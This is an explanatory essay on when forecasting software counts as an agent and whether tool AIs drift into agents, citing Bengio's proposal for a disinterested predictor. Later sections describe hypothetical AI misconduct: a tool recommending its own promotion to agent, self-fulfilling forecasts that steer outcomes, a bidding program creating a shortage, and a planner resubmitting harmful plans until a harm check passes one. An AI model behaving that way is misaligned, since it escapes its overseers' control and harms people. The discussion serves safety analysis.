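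One answer is that the goal lies in the optimizer's objective, the number that scores each simulated flight. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) look for this kind of objective, a quantity that choices respond to for its own sake rather than because it affects something else. For the planner, that quantity is distance from the target, and altitude matters only because it affects that distance.

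An objective alone is just a formula, so other researchers attribute the goal to the whole system. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, argue that interactions between a system's simpler parts can give it a kind of agency that the parts lack. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent as the combination of a goal, a generator of courses of action, a memory and an interface with the environment.

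The goal may also belong to the people who chose it. Foster notes that most AI agents act under authority from a person or organization, and that being able to do something doesn't imply permission to do it. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means from autonomy in ends. The balloon software has some autonomy in means, since it finds its own route, but the flight team decides where the balloon should go.

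Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that the answer depends on where an observer draws the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which is part of the person for some purposes and part of the surroundings for others. WeatherMesh could likewise count as part of the planner or as an outside source of information.

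These answers conflict less than they seem to. The objective specifies the goal of the search, the whole system achieves it, and the flight team can change it. The disagreement over which systems have a goal at all is harder to resolve.

### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice can step left or right. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse slips to the opposite side 25% of the time, so stepping right gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If the mouse slipped 75% of the time, stepping right would work only 30% of the time, and a mouse that had learned about the change would step left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

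Another check is to disconnect the action from its effects. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, moving the cheese should no longer affect that choice.

4D-Var passes both checks in the one-number model. Suppose the background is 1, tomorrow's thermometer reads $y$, and anomalies grow by a factor of $g$ each day. With equal error variances, the best estimate of today's anomaly is

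$$x = \frac{1 + gy}{1 + g^2}$$

If the thermometer reads 3, the estimate is 1.4 when $g$ is 2 and 1 when $g$ is 3. The search's choice therefore depends on how strongly the starting state affects the forecast. If $g$ is 0, today's anomaly has no effect on tomorrow's, and the estimate stays at 1 whatever the thermometer reads.

The Hurricane Fiona search by Hakim and Agrawal also adapts, since it created a separate storm when there was too little time to turn the hurricane.

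A frozen emulator fails the test. If a forecasting centre accidentally reversed the sign of every temperature anomaly in GraphCast's forecasts, GraphCast would not compensate. But its developers might retrain it if they knew the reversal was permanent. The larger system, which includes the emulator, its developers and the training process, therefore passes the test, with accuracy as its goal.

Kenton and colleagues treat thermostats the same way. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

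### Which world does the search respond to?

Both 4D-Var and the Fiona search adapt to a change's effect in the model, which may differ from its effect in the atmosphere. If real troughs began to affect hurricanes differently, a search through a frozen NeuralGCM would still produce the same solution.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar problem with a recommendation system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its user. If developers trained that model on people's past behaviour, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model and therefore the recommendations. Similarly, a weather search's response to the real atmosphere depends partly on whether the system includes retraining the emulator on new data.

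The balloon planner's choices depend more directly on the forecast. If a new forecast gives weaker winds in the upper layer, climbing has a different effect, and the planner may keep the balloon in that layer for longer. Loon's learned controller, Perciatelli44, also responds to the wind. But if engineers changed how the balloon moved, they could update the planner's simulation and get a suitable new plan immediately, whereas they would normally have to retrain Perciatelli44. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, a frozen controller like Perciatelli44 is generally not an agent, though the process that trained it is.

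This distinction is debatable, because the planner is also a fixed program that gives the same answer to the same inputs. Abel and colleagues argue that one observer can count any change in output as adaptation, while another can count only a change in the rule that maps inputs to outputs.

The trading desk is an easier case, because Kenton and colleagues use a firm that sets prices as an example of an agent. In the earlier example, reversing the penalties for a shortfall and a surplus moved the best bid from 30 to 80 MWh, and a competent desk would change its bid accordingly. It is harder to say which part of the desk is the agent. When Kenton and colleagues tried their method on a human and a robot with the same objective, it wrongly merged them into one agent. It could make the same mistake with traders and bidding software that both maximize the company's profit.

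### Acting, modelling and adapting

Miehling and colleagues build on this definition by setting three conditions for functional agency. A system must generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes so that it keeps pursuing the objective effectively.

They also grade each ability. The model of outcomes can contain correlations, the effects of interventions, or imagined alternatives to what happened. Adaptation can mean responding to the current context, updating a policy's parameters, or reconsidering the whole strategy. In their comparison, an autonomous car models interventions and adapts to context, while people reach the highest level of both abilities.

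The balloon planner most resembles the car. The balloon hardly affects the wind, so the planner's simulated flights give it a model of interventions even if WeatherMesh has learned only correlations. A trading desk scores higher because its people can abandon a strategy or question the objective.

Applying the definitions to all five systems gives these verdicts, which are inferences and not classifications by the researchers themselves:

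| System | Would its choice change if its effects changed? | Does it have functional agency? | How the boundary matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen emulator | No | No, it forecasts but selects no action | Including its developers and training adds the goal of accuracy |
| Emulator inside 4D-Var | Yes, for effects on the forecast | Only if revising an estimate counts as an action | Including retraining lets changes in the real atmosphere alter the model |
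| Search for a chosen storm | Yes, for effects on the forecast | Only if changing a simulated atmosphere counts as an action | The researcher who chose the storm may be inside or outside |
| Balloon planner | Yes | Yes | The team that chose the destination may be inside or outside |
| Trading desk with people | Yes | Yes, to a high degree | The software alone may only execute a strategy that people designed |

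The two tests agree on the frozen emulator, the balloon planner and the trading desk. They disagree on 4D-Var and the storm search because neither of those systems acts on the atmosphere. In the barometer experiment by Hakim and colleagues, for example, the search's only output was an estimate of past weather. The search is an agent with an epistemic objective if that estimate counts as an action, but only a calculation if an action must have an effect outside the computer.

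Foster's stricter definition places systems on a scale from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to systems that generate open-ended courses of action, and counts only the last as agents. The balloon planner searches among known actions using a model that engineers specified, so it would probably count as a planner rather than an agent. Foster also notes that automated trading systems execute strategies that analysts define, so on the trading desk it may be the people who generate open-ended courses of action.

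### Does the goal move, or does somebody add it?

A frozen emulator has no goal to transfer to the system around it. In the Fiona experiment, Hakim and Agrawal left NeuralGCM unchanged and added an objective and a search procedure, and the combination became directed towards a particular storm.

The best case for saying the goal "moves" is the heatwave search by Vonich and Hakim, which reused GraphCast's training penalty. Even there, researchers copied the formula from one program to another. GraphCast's weights were chosen in training to minimize that penalty, but the network doesn't minimize anything when it runs.

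Objectives leave traces in weights, but these can be hard to read. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from the weights alone. It did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly. That conclusion seems too strong, since running the networks on suitable data could still reveal which task each had learned.

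The word "moves" fits Perciatelli44 better, because its training reward shaped a policy that kept flying balloons towards their stations after training ended. A forecaster trained on decision costs can also take on part of the surrounding objective, as happened with the wind forecast that ended up at 40 MWh.

A system can also have a goal that none of its parts has. Kenton and colleagues analyse actor-critic learning, in which the critic's objective is to predict the reward for each action accurately and the actor's is to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither objective directly measures the reward received, but together the two components seek it. A less detailed diagram of the same system shows one agent whose objective is the reward. An emulator and a balloon planner divide the work similarly, except that the planner's objective is explicit and the emulator stops learning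 before the planner uses it.

### What the predictor contributes

The predictor provides the skill needed to reach the goal. Changing the planner's destination sends the balloon somewhere else with the same skill. If the forecast is replaced with random winds, the destination stays the same, but the balloon will probably miss it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a way to put numbers on this. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For one choice among $n$ options,

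$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(\text{choice})\big] - \ln\frac{1}{n}$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gives to the choice the system made, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the model favours better options. A system scores 0.69 if it always picks the better of two options and 0 if it picks at random. If it picks the better option 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives that option a probability of 0.8, and the score is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5$, or 0.19.

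Suppose a balloon can enter one of two layers, only one of which leads to the target, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The emulator identifies the right layer 80% of the time, and the planner always follows its forecast. With the boundary around the planner alone, the forecast is an input and the planner always makes the best choice given that input, so it scores 0.69. With the boundary around both components, the input is the actual weather and the system is right only 80% of the time, so it scores 0.19. A perfect forecast would raise the combined score to 0.69 without any change to the planner or its objective.

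Because the planner follows every forecast, the emulator's output also determines where the balloon goes. If an observer treats the forecast as the choice and the balloon's arrival as the goal, the measure gives the emulator alone a score of 0.19 too.

The test by Kenton and colleagues gives a better answer. Suppose a software error makes the planner enter the opposite layer from the one in the forecast. An emulator whose goal was to get the balloon to its destination would start indicating the wrong layer to compensate, but a frozen emulator would keep indicating the right one, and the balloon would usually miss. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can count a spurious goal as a real one, and suggest that studying how a system responds to interventions may help.

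Their measure does handle the lack of an actuator well. A system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, so the Fiona search scores 0 for the real weather of 2022. It can still score highly for the forecast pressure near where Sandy made landfall, because it lowered that pressure much more than any of 1,000 random changes did.

### The thermostat objection

A thermostat that heats a room exactly when it is cold scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the balloon planner. If even a thermostat has a goal, finding one in a weather system may tell us little about that system.

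Some definitions exclude thermostats. Miehling and colleagues exclude them because their fixed thresholds can't adapt if the effect of heating changes, and Kenton and colleagues exclude a thermostat considered without its designers. Abel and colleagues doubt that any such distinction is independent of the observer. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C could have the goal of setting the room to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Calling these goals meaningless requires a further principle, such as that a goal must help predict something.

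Another reply is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent that had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. The best route's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when they extended the target from one square to three, because more routes would have succeeded and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. By the same reasoning, bringing a balloon to a small target through changing winds is stronger evidence of a goal than drifting into a large region.

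However, these scores measure evidence, not sophistication. They add up over decisions, so a thermostat that has run for a year could outscore a balloon on a two-day flight. The grades that Miehling and colleagues use are more informative here. A thermostat reacts to one temperature, while the balloon planner compares the future effects of many possible actions.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that measuring in degrees doesn't make the result objective. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system. They also ask how specific a goal is, since a mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Another difficulty is that modelling agents that respond to one another quickly becomes computationally intractable.

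The goal of the Fiona search is clear, because anyone can read the target in the formula. A trading desk's goal is less clear, because a trader may care about the company's profit, a bonus or staying below a loss limit, and other traders may respond to each bid.

Agents built from language models can be harder to assess because their goals need not appear as a separate formula. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal representations. The tested agent's behaviour changed with task difficulty and with irrelevant cues that resembled goals, so behaviour alone was an imperfect guide to its goal.

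## Do forecasting tools tend to become agents, and what can limit that?

A ship-routing program and a balloon planner both search a forecast for the best path. The routing program shows its path to a captain, who can ignore it, while the planner sends its path to the balloon. In AI safety debates, a tool AI supplies information or options and leaves action to people, as the routing program does, while an agent carries out its own choices. People have argued since 2012 about whether very capable AI could remain a tool, and weather software offers a partial test of their arguments.

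### Display the plan or carry it out

The Singularity Institute studied the dangers of AI far more capable than people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He pointed to Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

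In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the result, while the agent executes it. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave the latter out, and Karnofsky thought this was possible for nearly all existing software and probably for much more capable AI. He saw no reason for a tool to deceive its users, because neither of its steps, calculating and explaining, is an instruction to bring something about. If it needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could then gradually drop some of their reviews as the process proved reliable.

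Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that "show the user the plan" is much harder to specify than it sounds. A chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, so someone must decide what counts as a good explanation. If the program scores explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs, it has an objective about a person. One reader gave the example of a program that tells a patient the disease is certainly fatal, after which the patient despairs and dies, making the forecast accurate. Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally advises people instead of acting. Computers allocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking anyone, but people mostly notice the programs that do ask.

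Weather software provides evidence for both sides. The Hurricane Fiona search produced a file and stopped, as Karnofsky would expect. The ship-routing system tested between Tokyo and Hakodate also had no motive to deceive, but its uncorrected wave forecast would have given a captain bad information.

### Could a tool recommend its own promotion?

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources its users control. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be better at planning than any of the others. For almost any goal, the best plan might therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan. The tool could become an agent as a side effect, or the plan could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

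One commenter on the post objected that a tool told to complete a limited task and stop would not create an agent that keeps going. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. Another commenter thought the tool would first need to be able to model changes to itself.

Existing weather planners can't make such a suggestion because they choose only among options that programmers have defined. A balloon planner picks altitudes, and a routing program picks the legs of a voyage. Giving the routing program control of the ship might save fuel, but that isn't one of its options. If a shipping company asked a general-purpose language model how to cut its fuel bill, however, the model could easily suggest connecting the routing software to the autopilot. Armstrong's argument therefore depends on both the range of plans a system can consider and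 how well it plans.

Habit could produce the indirect version without any such plan. A captain who has followed a hundred good routes may not examine the next one closely. One reader of Armstrong's post asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea, which is the more realistic worry for forecasting.

### Acting faster and choosing the data

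The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. The first is economic. People want to reach their destination, not just get good directions, and as software gets faster, waiting for a person to approve its choices becomes the main delay.

Forecasting tools can turn into agents because faster forecasts give companies more to gain from automating the decisions that follow. Suppose an energy trader needs 15 minutes to turn a forecast into a bid. If a conventional forecast takes 30 minutes, the whole process takes 45, and automating the trader's job would cut that by a third. If an emulator produces the forecast in three minutes, the process takes 18, and automating the job would cut that by five sixths.

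Gwern also argues that people eventually contribute nothing to human-computer teams. When such teams first played chess, grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided these games. Overseers who rarely intervene also lose the skill to do it well. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop automation in some places, but expects the pressure to automate to persist.

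The other reason is that agents can learn better, because they can choose their data. Suppose a research aircraft has ten dropsondes for two regions. Individual readings scatter by 4 units in one region and by 1 in the other, and the planner wants to minimize the sum of the squared uncertainties in the two averages. Five dropsondes in each region give

$$\frac{4^2}{5} + \frac{1^2}{5} = 3.4$$

Putting eight instruments in the first region and two in the second gives $16/8 + 1/2 = 2.5$, about a quarter less than an even split of the same ten instruments. Gwern reports that designs that adapt to the data can sometimes gain 50% or more over an even split.

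Targeted observation is the clearest case of this in meteorology, although its record is mixed. But the software that chooses the data doesn't have to collect it. In AR Recon, people still decide on the flights. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a system can design experiments from probabilistic predictions without being an agent trained by reinforcement learning. This weakens Gwern's second argument considerably, because much of the benefit comes from choosing the data well, whoever collects it.

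Human approval still takes time, which matters little for an aircraft with a target 36 hours ahead but much more for a large fleet. If 600 balloons each needed a new plan every six hours and a person spent five minutes reviewing each plan, the reviews would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working eight-hour shifts.

Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time for its exploration to pay off. Both conditions would be hard to meet in storm steering, because a system that learned by trial and error would have to do so on real storms.

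### Automating a task and widening a goal

4D-Var is the best evidence that forecasting tools don't inevitably become agents. Forecasting centres have run it automatically for decades, and at ECMWF nobody approves each step of the search. ECMWF's engineers have made the method more capable, but its objective is still to fit the background forecast and the readings, not to change anything in the outside world.

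This is consistent with Gwern's economic argument, since 4D-Var is a case where automation prevailed. But it shows that automation and the scope of a goal can change separately. People can fully automate a task with a narrow objective, or keep a person in charge of every action while the software plans for a very broad one.

The pressure to automate grows as the time available shrinks. A utility that decides a day ahead whether to send a de-icing crew has plenty of time for a ten-minute review. In a market that sets a new price every 15 minutes, the same review takes up most of the interval. Balloon flight is already largely automatic, although people set the destinations and took over much of the planning for the flight into Typhoon Dolphin.

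Goals have also widened, but people made those changes. A wider goal can make a system safer. After a balloon hit an airliner, for example, WindBorne made its planner take aircraft into account.

The scope of a system's goal can also grow while its formula stays the same. Suppose a program chooses bids to maximize the profit of one small wind farm. It can't affect the market price, so it does best by forecasting well. The owner then gives it control of many power plants. The plants could sell 100 megawatt-hours at 50 euros each, for 5,000 euros, but holding back 20 would raise the price to 70 euros and the income to 5,600. The objective is still profit, but the program can now increase profit by creating a shortage. Anyone checking whether a system's goals have grown should therefore look at what it controls as well as its objective.

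Outside forecasting, Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* looked back at the debate after 11 years. One reader credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because people were turning these models into agents as fast as possible. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the same move from chatbots that answer questions to agents that receive a goal and work out how to reach it. Much earlier, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* that he had once thought the difference between tools and agents might explain why experts seemed unworried about AI, but had changed his mind as he got to know the field.

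Language models are easier to turn into agents than weather emulators are. A language model can output a command or a program, which a little extra software can execute. An emulator outputs a grid of temperatures and winds, so someone has to add a planner to choose actions and a device to carry them out.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to keep prediction and agency separate even in very capable AI. Their 2025 paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals. It could help researchers or check an agent's proposed actions. They also suggest making agents safer by limiting what they know, what they can do and how far ahead they plan. Many weather planners already have all three limits. The gradient-based balloon planner, for instance, planned only 12 hours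 ahead.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the requirements in detail. Its predictor estimates the probability of one statement given others. Training should bring these estimates close to those Bayes' theorem gives for a fixed set of data.

Text poses a problem that thermometer readings don't, because people often write to persuade. If a company writes that its forecasts are the best available, the data would record only that the company wrote this. The predictor separately assigns a probability to the claim being true. This is meant to let it learn about people's goals without adopting them.

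The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that training may not reward or select a predictor because of the effects of publishing its answers. The predictor may learn to forecast those effects, and training may penalize it for forecasting them wrongly, but not for causing them. The rule also applies to choosing between saved versions of a model. Developers can't publish forecasts from several versions and keep the one with the smallest error, because that can reward self-fulfilling forecasts, as it did in the earlier fuel-shortage example. They may use the new outcomes only as ordinary records in the data for a later training run.

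Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number, $z$, that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, provided this is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and accuracy alone doesn't favour any of them. A predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is lower and 25% whenever it is higher. But left and right are interchangeable in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor $Q$ must treat them as mirror images:

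$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z)$$

If the predictor forecasts 75% at 5, it must forecast 25% at $-5$, which pushes the number away from 10, so it can't steer towards 10 from both sides. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't fully prevent steering even in this example. The paper does not analyse how many useful symmetries like this exist in the real world. It requires the training process to respect them, because a partly trained predictor almost certainly won't.

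Any agency goes into the scaffold, ordinary code around the predictor that people can inspect and audit. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1-p_{\text{withhold}}}$$

If publishing a forecast of a fuel shortage would raise the chance of riots from 1% to 3%, $\Delta$ is about 1.1, meaning the odds roughly triple. If the designers allow the odds to double at most ($\Delta$ = 0.69), the scaffold withholds the forecast. This rule is based on the assumption that withholding is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that other cases need separate analysis. Hurricane warnings are one such case, because a mistaken harm check could leave a coast unwarned.

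### What the proof assumes

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would raise the risk of the specified harm too much even behind the check:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Among predictors with the same training error, some share is dangerous before training begins. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest such share at any level of error, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply it by. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be no more than one in a million. But nobody can compute either number in practice, so the theorem is convincing only if there are good reasons to think both are small.

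Consequence-invariant training is the main reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, because it gives no direct signal favouring dangerous predictors. The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, for serious harm to occur, a harm check on a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The calculation is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in learned models often have a common cause. One misunderstanding of what harms people could produce all 10,000 mistakes, so the real share could be vastly larger.

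The guarantee also assumes that the data and the predictor's initial assumptions do not favour particular outcomes, that people specify the harm, and that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to a large risk. The method for separating claims from facts exists only as a list of requirements. The accuracy claims apply in the limit of ample data and computing power. The guarantee does not cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or interactions between several predictors.

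A disinterested predictor removes one possible source of unwanted goals, but people can still use it in an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, and anyone who does so can add unwanted goals. The Fiona search shows how little this takes, since Hakim and Agrawal added only a short formula and a standard optimizer to NeuralGCM.

### What people can do with an objective they can read

When the goal is written as a separate formula, people can inspect it before running the search. Anyone who looked at the property map for Hurricane Andrew could see whose losses hardly counted. A reviewer can also change one term and rerun the search to see how the plan changes, which is harder when training has built the objective into a network's weights.

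People can also restrict what the system does. Lu and Bengio recommend a layer of software that controls an agent's tools, permissions and network connections. Before an important action, independent checks assess its likely effects and whether anyone authorized it. The software can then allow the action, request another plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. They also suggest monitoring the agent through a one-way channel, so it can't detect or alter the monitor.

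Weather systems already use simpler limits. Loon had a separate safety layer to keep its balloons within limits, and trading companies cap their traders' losses. Such limits are useful because they work even when the planner is wrong. If a bidding program is allowed to sell at most 100 megawatt-hours, a wildly wrong wind forecast can't make it offer 1,000.

Human approval is less dependable because a person can spot a bad plan only with enough time and some information that didn't come from the planner. For a ship's route, that information could be a wave forecast from another model or a report from a nearby vessel. Approval from someone who sees only the planner's summary delays the plan without making it much safer.

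### What a readable objective doesn't prevent

An objective can be clear and still be harmful, as the Fiona formula would be if an attacker who could move real storms used it. Inspecting the objective helps only if the inspector is able and willing to stop the search. The treaty against hostile weather modification addresses part of this problem, but software can't enforce it.

People can also read a badly specified objective and miss what is wrong with it. A reviewer could have read the whole ocean-cooling formula that dried the simulated tropics, but it had no term for rainfall, so the reviewer would have had to think of rainfall to see the problem.

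An objective may also affect the result from outside the formula. In the earlier wind farm example, training on costs led the forecaster to predict 40 megawatt-hours when the average was 50. An operator who didn't know this might subtract another 10 as a safety margin and schedule 30. With the same penalties, this would raise the average cost from $50 to $100. The scheduling rule would look sensible to an inspector, because the first margin is in the forecaster's weights.

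Even a good objective gives bad results if the optimizer exploits the model's errors, and a harm check built on a learned predictor has the same weakness. Suppose the check wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. A planner that submits 1,000 different harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. This can happen without any intent to harm, if harmful plans score well and the planner keeps trying after each rejection. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover adversarial queries. Designers could reduce the risk by stopping the search after a few rejections and referring the case to a person, or by testing the approved plan with a second model that the planner can't query.
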